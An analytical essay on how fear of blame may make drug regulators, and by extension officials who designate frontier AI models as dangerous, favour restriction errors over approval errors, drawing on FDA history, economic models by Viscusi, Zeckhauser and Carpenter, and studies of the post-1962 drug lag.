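# Visible and invisible errors: how blame shapes regulators' decisions about dangerous AI capabilities

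## Two ways a regulator can be wrong, and which one gets noticed

Some products, most famously medicines, cannot be sold until officials have examined them. In the United States, a company cannot market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Officials with this power can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a beneficial one. Since the early 1970s, critics of the FDA have argued that the public punishes officials for harmful drugs but seldom notices when a good one is held back, which makes officials too cautious. People now apply the same argument to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments test the most capable models for dangerous abilities and restrict some of them based on the results.

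Two medicines show the contrast. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, an anti-inflammatory drug that the FDA had approved, because of an increase in side effects, including heart attacks and strokes. At Senate Finance Committee hearings that November, one of the FDA's own medical officers accused colleagues of discounting the advice of the agency's safety researchers, according to *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation. With misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers can cause, critics fault the FDA for approving a drug too late. Patients in some other countries could get it as early as 1985, but the FDA approved it only in December 1988, according to Econlib (2017). Critics call such a gap between a drug's availability abroad and its approval in the United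 States the drug lag. The institute cites an estimate that this delay caused between 8,000 and 15,000 deaths a year. Those deaths can't be traced to individual patients, so no family could have known that the delay had killed a relative.

### The two errors

A regulator makes an approval error when it lets through a product or AI model that turns out to do net harm. It makes a restriction error when it blocks, delays or limits one that would have done net good.

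| | The product would do net good | The product would do net harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials let it through** | Correct decision | Approval error: people can often identify the victims |
| **Officials block, delay or limit it** | Restriction error: the victims rarely know what they missed | Correct decision |

The word "net" matters because almost any drug strong enough to help will injure someone, so injured patients do not by themselves prove an approval error. Approving a harmless drug can be an error if it does nothing and patients take it in place of a treatment that works. Blame does not follow these distinctions closely. Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994 and then became one of its sharpest critics, gives the 1976 swine flu vaccine as his classic case of an approval error in an article for the Hoover Institution. The vaccine worked, but the epidemic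 never came, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute counts 532 cases of paralysis from a side effect unknown at the time, 32 of them fatal. Miller adds that a perceived error is much the same as a real one, which is surely right for the official who has to answer for it.

Most writers call the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors, but they disagree about which is which. Miller calls the approval of a harmful drug a type 1 error, while the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser call it Type II. Both usages can be defended because the labels depend on the starting hypothesis, so the plain names are clearer. In statistics, a Type I error means rejecting a true starting hypothesis, and a Type II error means keeping a false one. Approving a useless drug is a Type I error if the starting hypothesis is "this drug does not work", and approving a dangerous drug is a Type II error if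 the starting hypothesis is "this drug is safe".

### The critics' argument

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. When officials make an approval error, the victims are people with names, and others can trace the injuries to the product and to the decision that let it through.
2. When officials make a restriction error, the victims are statistical. Some number of people would have lived or recovered, but nobody can say which.
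3. Officials care about their careers and reputations, so they respond to blame, and blame follows the victims whom people can see.
4. Officials therefore restrict more than they would if they weighed both errors equally.

The argument depends on blame asymmetry, meaning that legislators, reporters and the public punish officials more for an approval error than for a restriction error of the same size. It also assumes that a death from delay counts morally as much as a death from a bad drug. In 1973 the economist Stanley Lebergott described this tradeoff to a Senate subcommittee as "choosing one set of deaths and suffering and illness and cost against another." The political scientist David Seidman quotes Lebergott in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) and agrees that the two risks are symmetrical in that sense. They differ politically because only an approval error gives critics grieving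 families to point to and a particular decision to condemn.

The claims about visibility are the best supported. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page on a website critical of the agency, illustrates them with an invented boy called Tommy. If a new drug's side effects kill Tommy, reporters interview his parents, and the officials who approved it face censure. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctor probably never learn of the drug. The manufacturer knows, but Cohrssen and Miller (2016) note in *The FDA's Dr. Nos* that companies hesitate to antagonize the FDA or alarm their investors by complaining. Patients can sometimes make a restriction error visible. In the 1980s, AIDS activists who knew which treatments they were waiting for protested at the FDA's headquarters, and Miller concedes that such groups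 have forced the agency to speed up approvals.

The critics rely mostly on testimony for their claim that officials respond to blame. In the early 1980s Miller led the team reviewing human insulin, the first drug made by gene splicing. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The story supports the critics' claim, but it comes from an opponent of the agency, and the drug was still approved quickly because Miller got the supervisor's boss to sign while the supervisor was on vacation.

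Better evidence comes from Richard Crout, who was defending the agency as director of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs. He spoke in August 1974 at hearings held by two Senate subcommittees and printed in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974). In response to a charge that managers leaned toward approval, Crout said it was absurd to suppose that a responsible manager would want his name permanently attached to a future drug disaster. He meant this as reassurance, but it is also the third premise of the critics' argument.

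The step from there to the conclusion is less secure, because blame is not the only pressure on officials. Drug companies want approvals and are in constant contact with the agency. In an exchange that Seidman reprints, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that pressure from industry was a thousand times greater than pressure from consumer groups. The day before Crout spoke, a panel of eleven current and former FDA employees testified. Senator Edward Kennedy summed up their evidence by saying that superiors never overturned their recommendations to approve a drug and questioned their judgment only when they recommended against one. A government inquiry found in 1977 that managers had sidelined some skeptical reviewers. It attributed this to the managers' own view that the agency should approve drugs more readily, and it did not find that industry dominated the FDA. Fear of blame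 therefore pushes officials toward restriction while other pressures push them toward approval, and we need evidence about outcomes to know the net effect.

The bias favors visible victims, so it doesn't always favor restriction. Seidman points out that society will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little, per life saved, on making mines safer. When the victims of lax rules are statistical, the same bias leads to too little protection.

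Some critics go further and hold that restriction errors are worse than approval errors of equal size, because only approval errors correct themselves. A bad drug on the market produces injuries, complaints and lawsuits until someone withdraws it, while a good drug that never arrives produces no signal. This is a fair point about fast and obvious harms, but it applies poorly to slow ones. Doctors in the 1940s and 1950s widely prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage, although no well-controlled study had shown that it worked. In 1971, some fifteen to twenty years after the mothers' treatment, the physician Arthur Herbst showed that their daughters had a markedly higher rate of vaginal cancer around puberty. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, used the case in his prepared statement to the U.S. Senate in 1974 to explain why the law should demand proof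 that drugs work.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea is much older than drug regulation. In an 1850 essay on what is seen and what is not seen, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat described a boy who breaks a shopkeeper's window. Onlookers console the shopkeeper by saying that the glazier will earn some money. They overlook the shoemaker, who would have had that money if the window were whole. Bastiat complained that people judge a policy by the effects they can see and ignore what would have happened otherwise. A patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug is overlooked in the same way, with far more at stake.

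The economist Milton Friedman applied this style of reasoning to the FDA. In the early 1970s he used a *Newsweek* column to publicize research by the economist Sam Peltzman, who had found that stricter drug laws cost consumers more than they saved them. Friedman's own contribution was to blame the agency's structure rather than its staff. In a passage reprinted in *Quotations*, a collection of economists' judgments on the FDA, he and his wife Rose wrote that the agency's behavior follows from its constitution just as a meow follows from a cat's. If that is right, better officials would behave the same way. Friedman concluded that the government should not regulate drugs at all. Most people who use the argument need not go that far. Miller, for one, would still legally require drugs to be shown safe and effective before sale, but would have certified private bodies do much of the reviewing.

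Critics most often quote a remark by Commissioner Schmidt, who said the agency could not find "one instance where a Congressional hearing investigated the failure of FDA to approve" a new drug. Schmidt added that hearings criticizing approvals had been so frequent over the previous ten years that the agency had not even tried to count them. Seidman quotes this from the record of hearings that two Senate subcommittees held on September 25 and 27, 1974, published as *Regulation of new drug R. & D.* (U.S. Senate, 1975). The Competitive Enterprise Institute prints a different version, in which the agency has been unable to count the hearings.

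Schmidt claimed only that he could not find a hearing that called the FDA to account for failing to approve a new drug. Congress had heard plenty about delay in general. In early 1973 a subcommittee under Senator Gaylord Nelson held five days of hearings, which its staff saw as a chance to refute critics of the drug laws, including those who charged that there was a drug lag. Kennedy opened the August 1974 hearings by listing "go slow policies" among the complaints against the FDA. Seidman mentions one drug, L-dopa, that may have won approval partly because members of Congress took an interest. Later the government's auditors told a House subcommittee, in GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*, that approval took an average of 20 months and delayed important drugs. The absence of the kind of hearing Schmidt looked for is still striking, and it is what the argument predicts.

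Schmidt nevertheless defended the drug laws. In the August statement he told the U.S. Senate that they struck a proper balance, and that in difficult decisions the agency would "knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety." He presented this as faithful administration of a law that set exacting standards. An agency may make the same decisions whether it is cautious because it fears blame or because Congress told it to be, so a record of caution is not enough to show that blame is the cause.

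The most recent and most vivid phrase comes from Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, who wrote in *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that when the FDA fails to approve a good drug, "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard." The article, dated August 27, is a version of a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that a Mercatus Center publication dates to August 26. The economist Walter Williams was already writing about the FDA's invisible victims in 1996.

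### What officials decide about a drug and about an AI model

A drug's maker begins with laboratory and animal studies. Before testing the drug in people, the company must file the results and its plan for human trials with the FDA. The trials usually run in three phases, from small studies of safety and dose to large controlled comparisons with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then submits all its evidence in a new drug application. FDA staff review it, often consult an outside committee, and either approve the drug for stated uses or send back a list of deficiencies. Before 1962, an application took effect automatically unless the agency rejected it within sixty days. Congress changed the law after the thalidomide disaster abroad, and the company must now prove that the drug works as well as that it is safe, and wait for approval. A regime that requires testing before release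 and lets the regulator veto release based on the results is called approval regulation. Its requirements are demanding. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938 and more than 72,000 for the anesthetic ketamine in 1968. Outright refusals are less common than the critics suggest. Crout told the senators that the FDA eventually approved most applications, so a restriction error at that stage would more often be a delay than a ban.

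A capability decision about a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, follows a similar order. Testers from the developer, a government body or an outside firm give the model tasks that stand in for a feared use, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Sometimes the model plainly succeeds. In other cases the testers cannot rule the ability out, perhaps because a determined user with better tools might get more from the model than they did. Either result can lead to a capability designation, an official or company finding that a model has, or may have, a dangerous ability. The designation triggers restrictions. The developer may have to postpone release, admit only vetted users, block certain requests or guard the model's files more closely, and in 2026 governments began to impose restrictions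 too. Unlike a drug trial, which measures both benefit and harm, a test for a dangerous ability measures only the danger, and nobody in the process is responsible for finding out what the excluded users would have done with the model.

That makes it easy to imagine AI officials repeating the pattern Schmidt described and over-designating, which means designating models as dangerous more often than a fair weighing of both errors would justify. Would they do this, and would it still be a mistake if the models carried a small probability of a very large and possibly irreversible harm? Critics of the FDA could compare deaths from bad drugs with deaths from delay because someone could at least estimate both. When a harm has never happened and might happen only once, caution could be correct even if it looks excessive in every ordinary year.

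## Models of a regulator who fears blame

A simple formula makes the critics' argument precise. Suppose a regulator must either release an AI model or hold it back for good, with no chance of further testing. The model is harmful with probability *p*. Releasing a harmful model does harm *H*, and holding back a safe one costs the public a benefit *B*. Release then has an expected loss of *pH*, while holding back has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Release is the right decision when

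*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Let *H* be 100 and *B* be 25, so that a bad release does four times as much harm as a good release does good. The threshold is 25/125, or 20%. A regulator who weighs both errors fairly would release a model with a 15% chance of being harmful. About one such release in seven would turn out badly, even though each decision was right.

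Now suppose the official minimizes blame rather than the public's losses, and that the blame for an error grows with its size. Let *a* be the chance that the public blames the official for an approval error and *c* the chance that it blames the official for a restriction error. The official weights each loss by the chance of being blamed for it, so the threshold becomes *cB* / (*cB* + *aH*). With *a* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.1, the threshold is 2.5/92.5, or 2.7%. These values are illustrative, not estimates of any real agency's incentives.

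The public would want any model with a risk between 2.7% and 20% released, but the official would block it. The public loses most when the blocked model is at the bottom of that range. A model with a 3% risk is worth 21.25 units on average, compared with 25 for a model known to be safe, and the official still blocks it. This is a pure case of over-designation, because the official estimates the danger correctly but weighs the outcomes differently from the public.

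Only the ratio of the two blame chances affects the threshold. An official whom the public blames equally often for both errors would use 20%, whether that blame is certain or rare. The problem is therefore unequal blame, not accountability itself, and exposing restriction errors would help as much as shielding officials from blame for approval errors. If reporters and patient groups tripled *c* to 0.3, the threshold would rise to 7.7%.

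The formula leaves out a lot. Most officials presumably care about the public as well as themselves, which would put their threshold between the two figures. Blame also can't grow in proportion to harm indefinitely. The most important omission is time, since real regulators can order more tests before they decide and can sometimes reverse a decision afterwards.

### Extra weight on deaths that a drug causes

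In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) model the asymmetry by counting some deaths more heavily than others. They consider a drug that raises a patient's chance of survival by *i* through its intended effect and lowers it by *r* through side effects. A patient who only wants to survive should take the drug whenever *i* is larger than *r*. But many people regard a death that a drug causes (an error of commission) as worse than one it would have prevented (an error of omission), and Viscusi and Zeckhauser think FDA policy reflects this attitude. They represent it with a weight *w* on deaths by commission, so the drug is worth taking only if *i* is larger than *wr*. If *w* is 1.5, a drug with a 10% chance of killing the patient needs more than a 15% chance of saving him.

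The two economists favor a weight of 1, and Zeckhauser had faced such a choice himself. When his wife Sally had stage 3 breast cancer, her doctors disliked the idea of a bone marrow transplant because the procedure kills 4% of patients. Pressed by the couple to estimate the benefit, the doctors guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The Zeckhausers accepted the net gain of six points, and she recovered. One recovery is weak evidence about the right value of *w*, but the figures show how much the decision depends on it. The transplant is justified at a weight of 1.5 but not at any weight above 2.5. A weight of 9, the ratio of blame chances in the example above, would require a benefit of 36 points.

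The argument for equal weights is strongest in a case like this, where one person bears both risks. It is weaker when a product can injure people who never chose to use it, because they have not agreed to trade one risk for the other. A weight above 1 might then reflect a moral view about imposing harm on others. Viscusi and Zeckhauser treat the extra weight as a bias that fear of blame makes worse, but the formula does not show whether a given regulator's *w* reflects a moral view or fear of blame.

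Viscusi and Zeckhauser suspect that the FDA departs even further from weighing risk and benefit fairly. In their simplified model, the agency sets a ceiling on risk and a separate floor on benefit, and a drug must meet both. With a ceiling of 3%, for example, the agency would reject the transplant however many lives it saved. Pessimistic assumptions can also compound. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite research on the Environmental Protection Agency, whose analysts sometimes used a near-worst-case value (the 95th percentile) for each of several quantities and then multiplied them, producing a risk estimate beyond the 99th percentile of the true distribution. They concede that the FDA's habits are less well documented and that outsiders cannot easily observe how it balances risk against benefit, so their model of the agency is a hypothesis.

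### Trying the less understood product

They also make a more surprising claim about uncertainty. Suppose a patient will need treatment in each of two periods and may switch treatments in between. Treatment 1 is familiar and works half the time. Treatment 2 is new, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so on average it also works half the time. For a single period, the two are equally good choices.

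Over two periods, starting with the new treatment is better. A patient who stays on Treatment 1 can expect one healthy period out of two. A patient who starts with Treatment 2 has an even chance of a healthy first period. A success is evidence that the treatment is good, and it raises the estimated chance of a second success from one half to two thirds. After a failure, the patient switches to Treatment 1 and has an even chance of a healthy second period. The expected number of healthy periods is therefore 0.5 × 1.67 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.085. Treatment 2 has this advantage only because doctors know little about it and can learn from trying it. If they had already seen 200 patients take it, with 100 successes, one more success would raise the estimate only to 50.2%, so they would learn almost nothing.

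A regulator has more to gain from learning than a single patient does, because every later user benefits. In the 2014 version, Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine a drug whose side effect will strike 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1% of users, with probabilities that make the average risk almost exactly 1%. On the day of approval, it looks as dangerous as a drug known to carry a 1% risk. Experience then reveals the uncertain drug's true risk. There is a one in ten chance that the figure is 5% or 10%, in which case the regulator withdraws the drug. Otherwise the drug stays, with an average risk below 0.3%. Approving the uncertain drug is therefore better for patients but worse for an official who fears blame, because only that drug can lead to an embarrassing withdrawal.

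Viscusi and Zeckhauser recall running a training program in decision analysis for FDA officials in the early 1980s and asking them why they would not act on estimated risks when some uncertainty remained. The officials usually answered that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe and that the FDA had never approved for that use. This answer fits the blame account well, although it is a thirty-year-old recollection by two critics of the agency.

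The argument for approving and learning holds only if early mistakes are survivable and reversible. Somebody must notice the harm, the regulator must be able to stop it, and the first round must not destroy what the later rounds were meant to improve. Suppose that *H* and *B* both build up evenly over two years, and that the regulator can withdraw a harmful model after the first year. A bad release then causes harm of 50 instead of 100, and the formula gives a fair threshold of 33% instead of 20%. If the harm all comes at once, or if nobody detects it in time, withdrawal prevents none of it and the threshold stays at 20%.

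Viscusi and Zeckhauser give an example in which a patient who dies gets no second round, and the uncertain treatment still comes out ahead, by 1.17 to 1. That patient has a 50% chance of dying in the first round whichever treatment he picks. The example therefore shows that an unknown risk can be better than a known risk of the same average size, but it gives no reason to take either risk when holding back is safe.

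They acknowledge that withdrawal can work poorly. Agencies hesitate to admit mistakes, and patients who already take a drug may want to keep it. Their example is the diabetes drug Avandia, which remained legal in the United States after it had left the European market, despite an alleged link to heart attacks. They also accept that waiting would be worthwhile if a day or a month of testing could settle the question. Their case for approval depends on side effects so rare that trials of ordinary size will miss them and only wide use can reveal them. They conclude that an agency whose drugs almost never need withdrawing is too strict, much as an engineer whose bridges never fall down is building them too strong. This argument is persuasive as long as society can withstand occasional failures.

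### Other reasons for a regulator to wait

Caution can also come from a sensible wish to learn before acting. In *Protection without Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004) treats approval as a question of when to act. In his mathematical model, a drug does harm at a fixed rate that the agency does not know. The agency continuously receives noisy trial results, which it uses to revise its estimate of that rate and reduce its uncertainty. Approval brings a political benefit, which is larger when more people have the disease, when they are better organized and when they have no other treatment. The agency prefers to receive this benefit sooner, so waiting also has a disadvantage.

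If the agency knew the danger exactly, it would approve any drug whose payoff exceeded its harm. Since it doesn't, it follows a stricter rule and approves only when

estimated danger < value of approval − value of waiting for more evidence.

The value of waiting is large early on, when new results could easily change the agency's mind, and it shrinks toward zero as evidence accumulates. The standard for approval is therefore strictest at the start and relaxes over time. Carpenter's agency cares only about expected harm and has no special aversion to uncertainty. It will still delay a drug that already looks worth approving, and it never approves some drugs, even though it has no formal power to reject them in the model.

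Waiting has this value only because approval is hard to undo. The FDA can recall a drug, but a recall does not win back the confidence of observers who have already concluded that the agency made a bad decision. Carpenter therefore calls approval "reputationally irreversible." Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, an article on whether drug-style approval would suit frontier models, point out that the power to remove a product makes approval reversible in fact. Both descriptions are accurate, because a withdrawal protects later patients, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser want, but does little for the reputation of the agency that approved the drug. An agency that guards its reputation will thus wait longer than one that cares only about patients. Carpenter's theory explains how caution can be rational, but it does not exclude fear of blame, which helps make approval feel final.

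The theory also predicts results that look like favoritism. Firms that have submitted many drugs can expect faster approvals because the agency knows their work better, and this can be true even of a firm with a worse safety record than average. The earliest drugs for a disease are often approved more easily than later ones. If the first drug cures half the patients, an equally effective second drug can cure only half of those who remain, so fewer people press for its approval. Carpenter's main purpose was to show that such advantages do not prove "capture", or control of a regulator by the industry it regulates, since the agency in his model produces them without it.

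Some errors arise because companies know more than the agency does. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) models a firm with private information about how good its product is likely to be. The firm can run up to two trials, whose results everyone sees, and can submit the product or abandon it along the way. Trials and submission both cost money. If the regulator approves the product, the firm gains the product's quality, *x*, and the regulator gains *x* − *k*, where *k* is the extra quality the regulator demands.

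A firm with a strong product may submit it after one good result. A firm with a weaker product and the same good result is tempted to bluff by submitting too, and the regulator cannot tell the two apart. Approving all such submissions would reward bluffing, while rejecting them all would block the strong products. Under some conditions the regulator's best response is to approve some and reject others, at a rate that leaves the weaker firm with nothing to gain by bluffing. As a result, the regulator makes both approval errors and restriction errors, which it would avoid if it shared the firm's information and could run its own trials.

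Fear of blame could enter this model by raising *k*, which reduces approval errors and increases restriction errors. Carpenter and Ting suggest that a high *k* may reflect the demands of a legislature afraid of a safety disaster. A legislature's considered instruction to be careful would also raise *k*. Carpenter and Ezell note that a high standard leads firms to test their products more than they otherwise would. The simple threshold formula omits this benefit.

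In this model, the regulator's errors depend on the firm's size and on how long it tested its product. Another trial is cheaper for a large firm than for a small one. When a small firm submits early, the regulator suspects that it is saving money on a weak product, and so rejects more of its submissions. Bad products approved after short testing are therefore more likely to come from large firms. After long testing the pattern reverses. A small firm probably would not have kept paying for trials unless it believed in its product, so the regulator trusts it more and approves more of its bad products. Restriction errors, in which the regulator rejects good products, are more likely to affect small firms after short testing and large firms after long testing. Carpenter and Ting then tested the predictions about approval errors on FDA data.

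A regulator's decisions also depend on who pays for testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, analyze a party that gathers costly evidence step by step to persuade an evaluator, as a drug company does with the FDA. They compare the outcome with the statistician Abraham Wald's solution for a single decision-maker, who in this case counts both parties' gains and losses. That decision-maker keeps testing only while the next piece of evidence is worth its price. In drug approval, the company pays for the trials and earns the sales, while the regulator answers for safety. The regulator can therefore ask for another trial without paying for it, even if the trial costs society more than it is worth.

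This would look like timidity from outside, but an official with no fear of blame might do the same. Henry and Ottaviani find that when evidence is expensive enough, society does best by giving authority to the party gathering it. The expense is substantial, since Carpenter and Ezell judge that the required experiments, more than the agency's decision itself, account for most of the cost of approval regulation.

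### Telling fear of blame from sensible waiting

An outsider might see a regulator refuse immediate release to every model with more than about a 2.5% chance of being harmful. With *B* still at 25, several very different regulators could make those same decisions.

| The regulator | Releases at once if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| Weighs both errors fairly, with *H* at 100 and no further testing possible | 20% |
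| Fears blame, with blame chances of 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.7% |
| Weighs both errors fairly but believes that *H* is 900 | 2.7% |
| Weighs both errors fairly, with *H* at 100, and can run a conclusive test that uses up a tenth of the benefit | 2.4% |

The last row uses the same arithmetic as before. Skipping the test gains 2.5 if the model is safe and loses 100 if it causes harm that cannot be undone, so immediate release is right only if the probability of such harm is below 2.5/102.5, or about 2.4%. A small loss from delay has almost the same effect on the threshold as a small chance of blame for delay. A law that required officials to count the harm from bad approvals nine times would also produce 2.7%, so Commissioner Schmidt's appeal to the law would fit these decisions equally well.

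Carpenter met the same difficulty in the debate about regulatory capture and proposed looking for predictions on which the rival explanations differ. For instance, if familiarity explains why large firms get faster approvals, their advantage should shrink once researchers control for how many drugs each firm has submitted before. Researchers can test explanations based on fear of blame in the same way.

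Once further testing would reveal nothing new, the regulator in the table who was waiting for evidence will release any model with a remaining risk below 20%, while the one who fears blame will keep refusing until the risk is below 2.7%. It would therefore help to know how often the extra studies that an agency demands change its decision. If they almost never do, learning is a poor explanation for the delay, though an agency that doesn't pay for the studies might demand them anyway.

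Written risk estimates would help identify a regulator who sincerely believes that *H* is 900. If officials record the probability and size of the harm before they decide, others can check whether the decision follows from those figures. The estimates would have to be honest, but an official who fears blame has a motive to inflate them.

Another approach is to find cases where blame changes but risk doesn't. After a scandal over one drug, a regulator who is learning from it should examine similar drugs more closely. If approvals also slow for unrelated drugs, fear of blame is the more likely cause, unless the scandal exposed a weakness in testing that affects them too. Comparing officials who work under the same law but face different degrees of public exposure would help separate fear from obedience to Congress.

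Withdrawals can also help show why a regulator is strict. A regulator that is strict because the law demands it, or because it believes the harm is very large, should be slow to approve and quick to withdraw. One that fears blame may be slow to do either, because a withdrawal draws attention to the original mistake. Avandia would fit this second pattern if the evidence against it was strong enough to justify withdrawal. But a regulator may also hesitate to remove a drug because patients already rely on it, and one case is not enough to show which explanation is right.

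Both theories predict faster approvals for diseases with well-organized patients, so finding them would not help to choose between the theories. In Carpenter's model the reason is that organized patients raise the payoff from approval, while for the critics it is that these patients make restriction errors visible.

Restriction errors are harder to measure directly. Carpenter and Ting considered counting drugs that the United States had rejected but other countries had used successfully. There were too few to analyze, because most drugs approved abroad are eventually approved in the United States too. A good drug that every country rejected would be almost impossible to identify.

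## What drug regulation shows about delay and its costs

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Around 1960 thalidomide left about 10,000 babies worldwide with severely deformed limbs and other birth defects. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because its maker had not tested it adequately, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. But companies could at the time distribute unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision, and Seidman reports that 1,200 physicians received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and their doctors had no legal duty to tell them it was experimental. American women who took these tablets early in pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies.

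Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimates that approving thalidomide would have caused another 10,000 to 19,000 casualties in the United States. Gieringer, a policy consultant who wanted the FDA to warn patients about drugs instead of banning them, thinks the country was largely lucky. Thalidomide's effects did not show up in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, so more laboratory tests might have missed them. Delay protected Americans only because other countries had already allowed the drug, and news of deformed babies arrived from Europe while the FDA was still considering the application.

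The 1962 law required proof that a drug works, gave the FDA control over tests on people, and required companies to get those people's consent. Critics object that thalidomide was a safety problem and that the FDA could already have rejected it under the 1938 law (Econlib, *Two Thalidomide Disasters*). This is a fair objection to the efficacy requirement, which became the focus of the argument about costs. It does not apply to the new controls on experimental drugs, because thalidomide had reached American patients as an experimental drug.

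### New drugs before and after the law

The number of drugs with a new active compound introduced in the United States fell from 233 in 1957–1961 to 93 in 1962–1966 and 76 in 1967–1971, according to *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978).

Peltzman, whose research Friedman had publicized, estimated how many drugs would have appeared without the law. He measured how closely the number of new drugs had followed demand between 1948 and 1962, using figures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors, and projected that relationship forward. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), he concluded that the law had cut new drugs from 41 a year to 16.

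Peltzman then used sales to estimate what the missing drugs were worth. If false advertising had led doctors to prescribe useless new drugs before 1962, demand for those drugs should have dropped as doctors learned that they didn't work. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later, found little difference and inferred that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman put the annual saving on ineffective drugs at about $100 million. He set this against losses of $300 million to $400 million from fewer drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

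Peltzman was more cautious about the law's effect on lives. He thought the safest conclusion was that it had so far neither prevented much harm nor delayed any extraordinary advance, although he suspected that faster approval would be worth a higher risk of another thalidomide. By 2005, in a passage reprinted in *Quotations*, he was calling the efficacy requirement "a public health disaster" and saying that delay could easily cause thousands of deaths a year.

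Sales are a poor guide to whether a drug works. Gieringer, who agrees with Peltzman that the law did more harm than good, points out that worthless patent medicines used to be extremely profitable. Doctors cannot easily tell whether a drug works from their own patients either, which is why they could prescribe diethylstilbestrol for years without good evidence.

The projection is a bigger problem because it attributes to the law the effects of everything else that changed after 1962. Lebergott told the Senate in 1973 that thalidomide had made patients, doctors and companies warier of new drugs, and that fewer drugs would have appeared even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Commissioner Schmidt noted that new drugs were also becoming rarer in England, France and Germany, and suggested that scientists had already made the easier discoveries.

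Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison to separate these explanations. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Wariness after thalidomide and a shortage of easy discoveries should have affected both countries. The table shows how many new drugs each country's companies discovered and introduced per dollar spent on research, with the figure for 1966–70 set at 100.

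| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

By the late 1960s, output per research dollar had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. British output then fell faster, after Britain introduced its own efficacy requirement. The three economists assumed that, without the 1962 law, American productivity would have declined at the British rate of about 15% a year. On that assumption, the law multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise in cost. A given research budget therefore produced 44% to 57% fewer new drugs than it would have without the law.

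The comparison relies on only two years of pre-1962 British data. But Grabowski and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that would understate the law's effect. For example, they counted the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, although British companies also had to meet American rules to sell in the United States. Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law greatly reduced the number of new drugs, but wrong to blame it for the entire decline.

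Defenders of the law also replied that the lost drugs were mostly ineffective or unimportant. The FDA said that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman answered that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant decline, and most lists by academics show one too. In expert ratings he collected, less than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962. If those ratings are right, the law reduced the numbers of effective and ineffective drugs in roughly equal proportion. But experts never agreed on which drugs were important, and an economist working for a government review panel concluded that the evidence did not allow a firm judgment about the law's overall effect on consumers.

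### Drugs that British patients could get

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the new drugs that patients could obtain in Britain and the United States. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), he found that nearly four times as many had become available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. His team later updated the comparison to March 1979 and found a similar ratio in nine areas of medicine, according to *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*.

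By the 1980s, American patients had become more likely to wait for a drug than never to get it. Britain was first to introduce 114 new drugs between 1977 and 1987, and the United States 41, according to *The drug lag*. But only 70 drugs were exclusive to Britain by then, compared with 54 exclusive to the United States. When Britain was first with a drug that both countries eventually had, it led by five years on average.

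These comparisons assume that under looser rules, American patients would have had the drugs available in Britain. That is reasonable for drugs held up in testing or review, but companies also decide for commercial reasons where to launch a drug first. Counting drugs also doesn't measure their value, so Wardell reviewed the medical evidence and surveyed doctors. British doctors considered the drugs important. Most American doctors had never heard of them, but those who had generally wanted them. This is some of the best direct evidence that restriction errors go unseen, even by the doctors who would have prescribed the drugs.

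The FDA at first denied that there was a problem. Henry Simmons, then director of its Bureau of Drugs, told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that he knew of no important foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" that Americans lacked. Seidman observes that this is nearly a tautology, since the FDA would hardly consider a drug safe and effective without evidence good enough for approval. Simmons's successor, Richard Crout, retracted the claim the following year. He agreed that some of the missing drugs offered gains in safety, effectiveness or convenience, and said that the law's standards made any lag in important drugs inevitable.

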